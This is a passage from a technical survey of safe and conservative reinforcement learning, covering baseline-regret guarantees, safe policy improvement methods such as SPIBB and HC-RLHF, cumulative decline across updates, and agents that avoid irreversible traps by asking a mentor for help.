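provided that $B$ is below $\sqrt{n}/30$. If $B$ grows as $\log n$, this regret grows at least as fast as $n/\log n$. With $B$ fixed at 10, the bound is only about 300 after a million rounds, which is less than $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 million rounds it is about 30,000, three times $\sqrt{n}$.

### The guarantees compared

The table omits constants and, except in Lattimore's case, the number of actions.

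| Method | Feedback | Baseline | Baseline regret | Regret to the best, adversarial | Regret to the best, independent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased Aggression (Even-Dar and colleagues) | Every action | Any | Constant | $\sqrt{n}\log n$ | No separate bound |
| Unbalanced MOSS (Lattimore) | Chosen action | One arm | $B$ | $nK/B$ times a logarithm, by another algorithm | $nK/B$ |
| Phased Aggression with estimates (Müller and colleagues) | Chosen action | Covers every action | At most 1 | $\sqrt{n}/\delta$, up to logarithms | $\sqrt{n/\delta}$, up to logarithms, by another algorithm |
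| COMPASS-Hedge | Every action | Any | $\log^2 n$ | $\sqrt{n}\log^2 n$ | $\log^2 n/\Delta$ |
| DUET (Hu and colleagues) | Each part of the chosen action | Covers every part | $\log n$ | $\sqrt{n/\delta}\,\log^3 n$ | $\log^4 n/(\delta\Delta)$ |

Only the bounds for Phased Aggression with full feedback hold with certainty, and only if the learner can divide its stake among actions, as an investor can. If it has to pick one action at random, these bounds also hold only on average. The theorems for the other four methods bound only expected regret, so a single run can fall much further behind. When the learner sees only the results of its own actions, a few misleading draws can cause the algorithm to raise the learner's weight too early. Hu and colleagues say they do not guarantee the result of any individual run. With the methods covered so far, an operator who has only bandit feedback must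 therefore choose between a nearly constant loss on average and a percentage limit, like that of Conservative UCB, that holds in almost every run.

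## How to choose the baseline and measure its value

An organization must choose a baseline before it can promise to stay within 10% of it. Zonlex can use the one landing page it has in service, but a hospital might choose between its written guideline, an older guideline and its doctors' current practice. These policies can have very different values, and the hospital may not know any of them exactly. Its choice determines both the level of performance it guarantees and how much reward the learner gives up to meet that guarantee.

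### The price of caution for good and bad baselines

For fixed-length episodes, the budget calculation put the extra regret from a cumulative promise at no more than

$$\frac{\xi^2}{4}\times\frac{\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}$$

for a learner whose ordinary regret is at most $\xi\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ exploratory episodes. Only the second factor depends on the baseline. Scale the rewards so that the best policy is worth 1, and suppose the learner's ordinary regret is at most $2\sqrt{m}$. Then $\xi^2/4$ is 1, and the second factor is the extra regret itself. Dividing it by $\Delta_0$ gives the number of baseline episodes.

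| Baseline's value | Extra regret, 10% tolerance | Baseline episodes, 10% tolerance | Extra regret, tolerance of 0.05 | Baseline episodes, tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 58 | 13 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 110 | 19 | 21 |

The factor equals $1/\kappa - 1/(\kappa+\Delta_0)$, so it never exceeds $1/\kappa$. With a fixed tolerance of $\kappa = 0.05$, this limit is 20 for every baseline. With a percentage tolerance, $\kappa$ shrinks with the baseline's value. For example, if the tolerance is 10% and the baseline's value is 0.1, $\kappa$ is 0.01 and the limit is 100.

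These are worst-case figures, and if rewards can't be negative, they overstate even the worst case for the weakest baseline. The formula puts the learner with a 10% tolerance 1.1 below its floor after about one exploratory episode, but with a floor of 0.09, one episode can fall at most 0.09 short. With that limit included, the deficit peaks at 0.36 after four episodes that earn nothing, and the extra regret falls from 99 to about 32. The same correction reduces the 19 in the last row to 3.6 and hardly changes the other rows. A weak baseline still adds the most regret under a percentage tolerance, but by a smaller margin.

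The factor also refines the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, which contains $1/\kappa$ without the second term. For a baseline worth 0.99 and a 10% tolerance, $1/\kappa$ is about 10, while the full factor is only 0.9. The two results are compatible because the earlier theorem excludes baselines very close to the maximum. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* shows that the two expressions differ by at most a constant factor in the hard cases the earlier theorem covers.

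With a strong baseline, caution loses little reward, although it may still take many episodes. Under the fixed tolerance, the learner plays the 0.9 baseline for 133 episodes but loses only 0.1 in each, relative to the best policy. However, a strong baseline also leaves little to gain. Over 1,000 episodes, the best policy would earn 100 more than this baseline. Ordinary learning may lose 63 of that, and caution another 5.8 under the 10% tolerance, so the operator can count on a gain of only about 30. With the 0.5 baseline, the same calculation gives a gain of about 420.

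A baseline worth 0.1 leaves even more room for improvement, but its floor of 0.09 guarantees almost nothing, and the learner could still have to follow the baseline for many early episodes before it can explore without breaking that guarantee. The best choice is usually the strongest policy whose value the operator knows well. If only a weak one is available, an absolute tolerance avoids most of the delay, and the operator can set a separate minimum at the lowest value they can accept.

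### When the baseline's value is an estimate

When the promised floor is a percentage of the baseline's value, it depends on an estimate of that value. If the true value is 0.5 and the tolerance is 10%, an overestimate of 0.56 sets the floor at 0.504, so even the baseline falls below it. Underestimating the value at 0.45 sets the floor at 0.405, which permits a shortfall of 0.095, almost twice the intended 0.05. If each episode is a click or no click, it takes 400 visitors to measure the value to within about 0.05 and nearly 10,000 to get within 0.01.

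A larger sample is not always available, especially in problems with many states. But the operator may not need the baseline's exact value, because a new policy can be judged safe if it is known to beat the baseline by some amount. This difference can be much easier to establish than either policy's value.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, by Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, builds on this idea. The operator has a fixed set of logged data and wants one new policy that is sure to be at least as good as the baseline. From the data, the operator estimates the transition probabilities for every state and action, together with a limit on the error of each estimate. Every environment $M$ within those limits is a plausible model. The standard test accepts a new policy $\pi$ only if

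$$\min_M V_M^{\pi} \;\ge\; \max_M V_M^{\pi_b}$$

The left side uses the model that is worst for the new policy and the right side the model that is best for the baseline. Only one model can be true, so the test may compare two situations that can't occur together. Petrik and colleagues instead compare both policies within the same model and look for the policy that does best in the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_M \left(V_M^{\pi} - V_M^{\pi_b}\right)$$

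The difference in brackets, with its sign reversed, is the baseline regret in one plausible model, which explains the name *robust baseline regret*. The maximum is never negative because copying the baseline gives a difference of zero in every model.

In one example, the new policy makes a better choice than the baseline at the start, which is worth 1. Both policies then pass through the same poorly understood state, where they act identically and the outcome is either very good or very bad.

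| | Favorable model | Unfavorable model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The standard test compares −9 with 10, so it rejects a policy that is better than the baseline by 1 whichever model is true. It would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because −10 is less than 10.

Sometimes only a random policy guarantees an improvement. Suppose one change gains 1 in model A and nothing in model B, while another gains nothing in A and 1 in B. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains 0.5 on average in either model.

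#### Why the exact problem is hard

Comparing policies within one model makes the calculation much harder. To find the worst plausible model for a single policy, a computer can pick the least favorable transitions in each state separately. With two policies, it has to find transitions that lower the new policy's return relative to the baseline's, and a choice that does this in one state may do the opposite in later states. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst difference for one given policy is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

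The difficulty disappears if the operator knows exactly what happens when the baseline acts. The baseline then has the same value in every plausible model, so the standard calculation also solves the new problem. Petrik and colleagues base an approximate algorithm on this case, treating the estimated transitions under the baseline's actions as exact. They argue that this may be acceptable because logs often come from running the baseline, so those estimates should be fairly good, and because errors often affect both policies in similar ways.

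The experiment used a grid that represents customers moving through a website, with results averaged over 40 runs. When data were scarce, the algorithm improved on the baseline significantly more than the alternatives did. Treating the estimated model as exact could produce a policy far worse than the baseline. The data came from a random policy, so the argument about logs didn't apply, but the algorithm still worked.

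A second experiment concerned a battery that buys and sells electricity. The physics of the battery is well understood, so only the price's movement between ten levels is uncertain. The baseline distinguished only three price levels. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, but these results are averages of only five runs.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A simpler way to combine the two policies is to change the baseline only where the logs contain enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this with an algorithm called SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the logs for each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among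 those that reach the threshold.

Suppose a doctor's policy gives patients with some condition treatment A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The logs contain 400 cases of A, 15 of B and 240 of C, and the threshold is 100 cases. The new policy still uses B 30% of the time, even if B looks best after its 15 cases, and gives the other 70% to whichever of A and C looks better.

This is the reverse of optimism, because SPIBB doesn't change how often it uses B while B's value is uncertain. If the new policy later produces another batch of data, the results from the 30% of patients who receive B will help reduce that uncertainty. A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. Laroche and colleagues have no safety theorem for this variant, although it was even safer in their experiments. They note that it may be less suitable when data arrive in several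 batches, because it can stop collecting information about an action too early.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the original version falls short of the baseline by no more than a margin minus the improvement predicted by the estimated model. The margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, so the theorem can cover data in which some actions are very rare. But the margin is wide. In a test environment with 25 states, four actions and a discount of 0.95 per step, reducing it to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million cases for each action in each state, if no policy's value exceeds 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Practical thresholds have to be far lower, so the evidence for their safety comes from experiments.

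In these experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated a new dataset and trained new policies 100,000 times, then measured the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB did better than the existing methods on both measures. They excluded Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm from the comparison. That algorithm assumes there is no error in the baseline's actions, which amounts to ignoring uncertainty altogether when the baseline takes every action some of the time, as it did in all their experiments. They also found that the safety test required for the algorithm's guarantee failed consistently.

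SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, as *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) points out. A company that designed its own policy has these, but a hospital with only treatment records doesn't. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses this case by estimating the baseline.

### Testing a whole policy before using it

An operator can also leave the choice of a new policy to any learning method and check the result before putting it into service. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed such a check. The user sets a minimum value and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm then does the following:

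1. It puts a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find one candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass.
3. It reweights the test episodes by importance sampling and computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

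The split keeps the chance of accepting a bad policy from growing with the number of policies examined. If the operator tests two bad policies on the same data and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With thousands of bad policies, at least one is almost certain to pass. The algorithm can examine any number of policies on the training set because it tests only one of them on the test set.

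The minimum value required of a new policy doesn't have to come from a baseline. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the initial policy's value, which made that policy the baseline. The guarantee then applies to the estimate, so if the estimate is too low, a policy can pass the test and still be worse than the baseline.

They compared three ways to compute the lower bound. The most careful makes no assumption about the shape of the data and needed 900 episodes to find an improvement in Mountain Car, or 400 with extra precautions against overfitting. A bootstrap version could find improvements with as few as 50 episodes, but its error rate can exceed $\delta$ for some distributions. With $\delta$ at 5%, the measured error rate was below 0.6% in Mountain Car. It was zero in a small grid and in a marketing simulation based on real company data, although the marketing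 results came from only ten trials.

In most of these experiments, the algorithm ran repeatedly and reused old test data, which technically invalidates the guarantee after the first policy change. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because reuse made the tests much more powerful. The low error rates suggest that reuse did little harm in these experiments.

#### Judging by preferences

In many applications nobody can write down the true reward, but people can say which of two results they prefer. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, extend the test to this situation. Their algorithm, POSTPI, optimizes a policy from a dataset of human preferences and then applies a safety test. The user chooses an initial policy and an error probability $\delta$. Tse and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, POSTPI doesn't return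 a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward, which the algorithm never observes. They report that this guarantee held reliably in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks.

POSTPI is therefore a true baseline test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for language models but tests against a fixed safety threshold. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. The language model must then be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays below the threshold $\tau$.

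During training, HC-RLHF adds a generous safety margin to the estimated cost to make the trained model more likely to pass the final test. The test uses prompts held out from training to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost, and rejects the model if the bound is above the threshold $\tau$. With 4,000 test responses, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is only about 0.1 above the measured average, so the test can be quite precise. If the model fails, the operator may return to the original model, but the method doesn't check whether the original meets the threshold.

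Chittepu and colleagues measured the error rate in 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. The permitted error rate was 10%, and no trial returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this result rules out error rates above about 9.5% at the 95% level, which is just enough to support the claim. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that training with the margin produced models below the threshold, but not how well the test catches a model above it.

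A second experiment tested five thresholds on a larger model, Llama 3.2-3B, with only one trial for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the extra margin or the test, failed the two strictest. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

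The guarantee covers the cost model's score rather than harm itself, so a type of harm that the cost model misses can't make a new model fail the safety test. The fixed threshold is also a problem, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. As in conservative dueling bandits, such comparisons don't show where zero lies, so a threshold of zero has no fixed meaning. (Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push the scores of harmful and harmless responses apart, but HC-RLHF leaves them out.) Comparing the new model with an initial policy would avoid this problem, but the new model could then pass by being no worse than a harmful original.

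### How small losses add up when the baseline moves

An operator who finds a better policy will want to use it as the new baseline. This raises the standard if the new policy is really better. But if each update only has to stay within 10% of the current policy's performance, performance can fall to 90% of the original after one update, 81% after two and 59% after five, even though every update meets this requirement. If each update is instead compared with the original baseline, performance cannot fall below 90% of the original, however many updates there are.

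Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time, and the paper examines which rules would be safe.

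They call an update acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a set margin and at least one measure improves. This rule can allow every measure to fall over several updates. For example, with a margin of 2 points, a scan reader might start by detecting 87% of blocked arteries and correctly clearing 89% of healthy patients. One update raises detection by 1 point and lowers clearance by 2. The next raises clearance by 1 and lowers detection by 2. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1 point. After ten such pairs, the reader would detect 77% of blocked arteries and clear 79% of healthy patients.

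Comparing every update with the initial version prevents this, but it doesn't protect improvements. If detection has risen from 87% to 95%, an update that lowers it to 86% is still acceptable, provided that clearance is slightly better than it was at the start. A sensible rule would require an update to pass both comparisons, but it would still be exposed to errors in the tests.

If each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability $\delta$, frequent testing makes a mistake likely. Thomas and colleagues originally bounded the chance of passing at least one bad policy in $k$ updates at $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With $\delta$ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 20 updates would require lowering $\delta$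 to 0.25%, which takes about three times as much data for the same precision.

Feng and colleagues developed two rules that limit errors over the whole sequence of updates. One controls the expected number of bad approvals, and the other controls ratios of bad approvals and bad benchmarks. In simulations, performance regularly declined under simple rules that lacked such control. The new rules limited the decline and approved nearly as many useful updates as the simple ones. These results assume that patients and data sources don't change over time.

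Thomas and colleagues mention the option of using the best policy found so far as the baseline, to try to prevent any decline. The value of that policy is probably overestimated, because chance helps determine which policy has the highest estimate. If 20 policies are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, the highest estimate is on average about 0.019 too high. With a baseline worth 0.5 and a 10% tolerance, this error equals more than a third of the permitted shortfall of 0.05. The operator can avoid it by measuring the chosen policy again on new data before raising the performance floor.

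The baseline's value can change even if the policy stays the same. If Zonlex's page earns 0.5 clicks per visitor in spring and 0.4 in summer, a floor of 0.45 becomes impossible to meet. If the page earns 0.6 in winter, a learner earning 0.46 still meets that floor, despite being 23% below the baseline. Continuing to send some visitors to the old page allows the two to be compared over the same period. With 500 such visitors a day, one day's estimate is accurate to within about 0.044, almost the whole tolerance of 0.05, so the comparison has to cover several days.

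### When there are several baselines

If an operator has several trusted policies, the most obvious benchmark is the one with the highest value, but a combination of them may be better. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) describes one such combination, *max-following*, which in every state follows whichever policy would collect the most reward from there onwards.

Suppose a delivery has a highway stage and then a city stage. Policy A earns 0.6 on the highway and 0.3 in the city, for a total of 0.9. Policy B earns 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of 0.8. Max-following starts with A because 0.9 is more than 0.8. In the city it switches to B and finishes with 1.1, more than either policy earns alone.

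A related benchmark, *max-aggregation*, picks from all possible actions the one that would give the highest expected return if the best of the policies took over afterwards. It can therefore choose an action that none of them would take. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) shows that both combinations are at least as good as every individual policy, but neither is always better than the other.

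These benchmarks depend on the value of every policy in every state, which the operator usually has to estimate. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) proves that even the worst policy that always follows an almost-best option is competitive with the best single policy, so moderate estimation errors aren't disastrous. The paper's algorithm learns the values one step at a time. In experiments, the resulting policy was at least as good as every original policy and sometimes much better.

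A promise to stay close to the value of such a combination is much harder to keep than a promise to stay close to that of a single baseline. In the delivery example, a 10% tolerance puts the floor at 0.99, above the values of both A and B. A learner whose budget runs out can't recover by returning to either baseline, and it can't use the combination until it has learned when to switch. If the promise must hold from the first episode, the operator needs a single baseline with a known value and can treat the combination as a target for learning.

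Low regret can be hard to guarantee even against the better of two single policies. With bandit feedback, Lattimore's condition implies that a learner can't keep its regret to both of two fixed arms much below $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 100 over 10,000 rounds.

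## What to do when a mistake cannot be undone

Playing the baseline refills a budget only while the baseline still works. Zonlex can restore its old page after a bad experiment and earn the usual revenue from the next visitor, but a pilot who takes the controls after a crash can't recover what was lost. A *trap* is a situation from which lost reward can never be recovered. The budget methods assume there are no traps, either because every episode starts afresh or because, as in the proof for CUCRL2, the learner can always reach every state again.

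### Two untried actions

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a small example why a learner can't find traps safely by itself. In one environment, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that the two actions trade places. The learner has to make its first choice before either action has produced any data. If it picks a with probability $p$, it survives with probability $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. When both environments are equally likely, its expected total over $T$ steps is

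$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,T + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p)\,T = \frac{T}{2}$$

The best policy earns $T$, so the learner loses $T/2$ on average, and its regret to the best policy is $T/2$ or more in at least one of the two environments. The learning method makes no difference, because $p$ cancels and there is nothing useful to learn after the first step. Even the most careful algorithm has no lower regret to the best policy than a coin flip, so a designer can't use this regret as a goal.

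### An agent that has to try everything

A designer could set a weaker goal, *asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually acts as well as possible from its current situation, whatever mistakes it made earlier. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that, under an assumption about the environment, even an agent that meets this goal is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated.

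To be asymptotically optimal in every environment, an agent must keep repeating every possible sequence of actions forever. Suppose it tries one sequence three times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. A second environment could behave like the real one until the fourth try and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same data in both, so it would never make the fourth try in the second environment either. It would miss the maximum reward forever and so not be asymptotically optimal there. If one of the sequences it must repeat destroys it with a probability of 1% each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%.

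Under the theorem, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, "inaccessible" means that the agent has lost the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot in that condition would have lost most of its other abilities too. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. It also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so reliable prior knowledge could let an agent avoid both outcomes.

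An agent that simply maximizes expected reward under its beliefs may eventually stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50% chance that the reward never changes. With a discount of 0.9 per step, trying the second action once early on raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its belief that the reward will never change rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the familiar action, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world, but such an agent may never find the best policy.

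### A standard that the learner can meet

Suppose the learner in the mirrored environments has a *mentor*, a baseline policy that can act in its place. If the mentor always takes the safe action, the learner can let it act once, copy that action from then on and lose nothing relative to the mentor. If the mentor chooses at random, it loses half the total reward on average, and a learner that copies it still has no regret relative to it. The learner can therefore avoid regret relative to the mentor in either case, but its protection from traps depends on how well the mentor avoids them.

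Because a learner could meet this standard by always copying the mentor, researchers also bound the number of requests for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the learner then needs a rule for when to ask. A budget check can't serve as that rule because no budget allows for a permanent loss. The learner has to decide whether to ask before it acts, and it can explore only by watching what the mentor does.

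### Delegating an action that might be a trap

In delegative reinforcement learning, the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes one of the best long-term actions with probability above some $\epsilon$. Kosoy's learner starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both the environment and the mentor's habits. The learner then does the following:

1. For a stretch of steps, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis.
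2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on the list. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the learner delegates the step to the mentor.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

Step 2 relies on the mentor avoiding traps under every hypothesis, so an action that the mentor sometimes takes must be safe. In the mirrored environments, the mentor takes only action a under one hypothesis and only action b under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the learner delegates and learns from the mentor's choice which environment it is in.

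The learner can become much better than its mentor. Once it has learned that the mentor sometimes takes the best action, it can take that action every time. In a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, even a mentor that picks arms at random is good enough. Regret can therefore be bounded relative to the best policy, which the mirrored example showed to be impossible without help.

If each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, a run effectively lasts $m = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy proves bounds of order $m^{3/4}$ on regret and $m^{1/4}$ on the number of delegations. For a million steps, these powers are about 32,000 and 32, but the bounds also include other large factors. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and a recoverable mistake loses about ten steps' reward. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, the regret bound exceeds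 the most a learner can lose unless $m$ is at least about 350 million.

The guarantee also leaves a small chance that the learner rules out the true hypothesis, after which it may enter a trap. The regret bound accounts for this risk. Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

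A learner in a complex environment rarely sees the same state twice, so it can't rely on observing the mentor in each one. In response to their negative result, Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that keeps beliefs about whole environments and about the mentor's policy. It asks for the mentor's help more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In a small environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

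Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own choices more cautious. Their agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then picks the policy whose lowest value under any of those models is highest. In the following example, the last two columns give the value of each action under each model.

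| Model | Belief | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers only A and B. It chooses the new action, whose worst case is 0.8, over the familiar one, whose worst case is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers C, which lowers the new action's worst case to 0, so it stays with the familiar one.

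To decide whether to ask the mentor to take over, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 15%. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0.

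If the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, the agent's value eventually reaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't prove how fast either happens, so an operator can't tell how many requests to expect.

The other theorem concerns events that have never happened. The designers choose a class of events by how hard they are to compute. For any event in that class, a high enough $\beta$ ensures, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the agent is never the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event, which helps when they can't list everything that could go wrong.

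### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, obtain actual rates without a finite list of states. They describe each state by $n$ numbers and assume that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as suitable in a similar one. A doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, probably also suits a spot of 3.1 mm. The learner proceeds as follows at each step:

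1. It predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. It finds the most similar state in which it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that same action. If even this state differs by more than a threshold, the learner asks again and copies the answer.
3. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random in a small share of steps, to improve its predictions.

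If each state is described by one number and the learner runs for a million steps, the threshold is about 0.001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner asks the mentor for help about 32,000 times in random checks and about 1,000 times in unfamiliar states. It still takes a wrong action about 32 times. But each time, the mentor has taken that action in a state at most 0.001 away, so the error changes the chances of what happens next by only about 0.001. Together, these errors add about 0.03 to the chance of irreversible harm. Such harm could lose the learner up to a million steps' reward, so the expected regret is about 32,000.

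In general, both the regret and the number of requests are of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The exponent approaches 1 quickly as $n$ grows. With ten numbers per state, the formula gives about 530,000 requests in a million steps, and requests fall to a tenth of all steps only after $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than proportional to $T$ when $n$ is large, and suggest that an initial dataset could improve them considerably. The bounds also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

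This learner never observes a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it cannot discover that another action would earn more. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* had already established the safety part of the result for one algorithm. The later paper extends it to total reward and to any algorithm that meets certain conditions.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, combine a precedent theorem like Cohen and Hutter's with a rate of learning. Their agent maximizes expected reward under its beliefs, with no special worst-case calculation. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long period of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue. It then prefers what it knows to an untested scheme, which could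 raise its reward by at most 1 per step but might bring a reward as low as $-L$.

The agent can have several mentors. At each step $t$ when none of them is in control, there are two triggers for handing over:

1. *Safety.* If the best policy the agent can find has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor acts for that step.
2. *Exploration.* With probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

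If neither trigger applies, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, measured as a discounted average of future rewards. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to all rewards being $-L$ from now on. Rewards are otherwise at most 1, so the value is at most $1-(L+1)q$, which reaches −1 when $q = 2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough for a mentor to take over.

The safety trigger occurs only a limited number of times, on average at most

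$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the agent's initial belief in the true environment. For $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, this is about 7 million steps over the agent's whole life.

The exploration trigger adds much more supervision in long runs. At step one million with the same $\gamma$, a mentor takes over with 1% probability at each step and stays for 230 steps. Mentors are therefore in control about 70% of the time, and this share falls below 10% only after about 50 billion steps. The handovers have to be long because a mentor's strategy may take a while to pay off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the agent look less far ahead, mentors would act about 19% of the time at step one million.

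#### How close it comes to the best mentor

At each step, the *gap* is the amount by which the agent's expected value from that point on falls short of the best mentor's, or zero if the agent does at least as well. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of the squared gaps is at most of order $T^{2/3}\ln T$. For any small $\varepsilon$, the number of steps with a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ also grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. They summarize this as a regret of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ to the best mentor. The plain sum of the gaps, which is closer to the usual meaning of regret, can be larger because squaring shrinks small gaps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most of order $T^{5/6}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

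The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. If mentors take over with probability $\eta$, the handovers take time proportional to $\eta T$. The other loss comes from the agent's ignorance of what the mentors could achieve, and its bound grows as $1/\eta^2$. Both scale as $T^{2/3}$ when $\eta = T^{-1/3}$.

#### Why it doesn't cause simple new events

For the safety theorem, the agent's initial beliefs cover every environment that a computer program can simulate, and a program of $b$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-b}$. If a program of $k$ bits can recognize some event $E$ from the agent's history, the agent always has to consider the hypothesis that the world behaves as usual until $E$ first happens and gives a reward of $-L$ forever afterwards. Like the sudden change of behavior that undermined KL penalties, this hypothesis fits all the data from before $E$, so until then it keeps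 roughly $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the hypothesis that nothing changes.

In this design, the hypothesis makes the agent cautious. If $L$ is large enough, any action that would complete $E$ has an expected value of −1 or less. The agent either finds a better action or hands over to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for some constant $C$, if

$$L \ge 2^{k+C}$$

then the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has. This holds with certainty, whereas the earlier precedent theorem holds with high probability. If the mentors are themselves short programs, $E$ can be "an action that no mentor would take here", and the agent then never takes such an action.

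The protection gradually weakens once mentors have set a precedent. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of $E$, but it could cause the 37th without violating the theorem.

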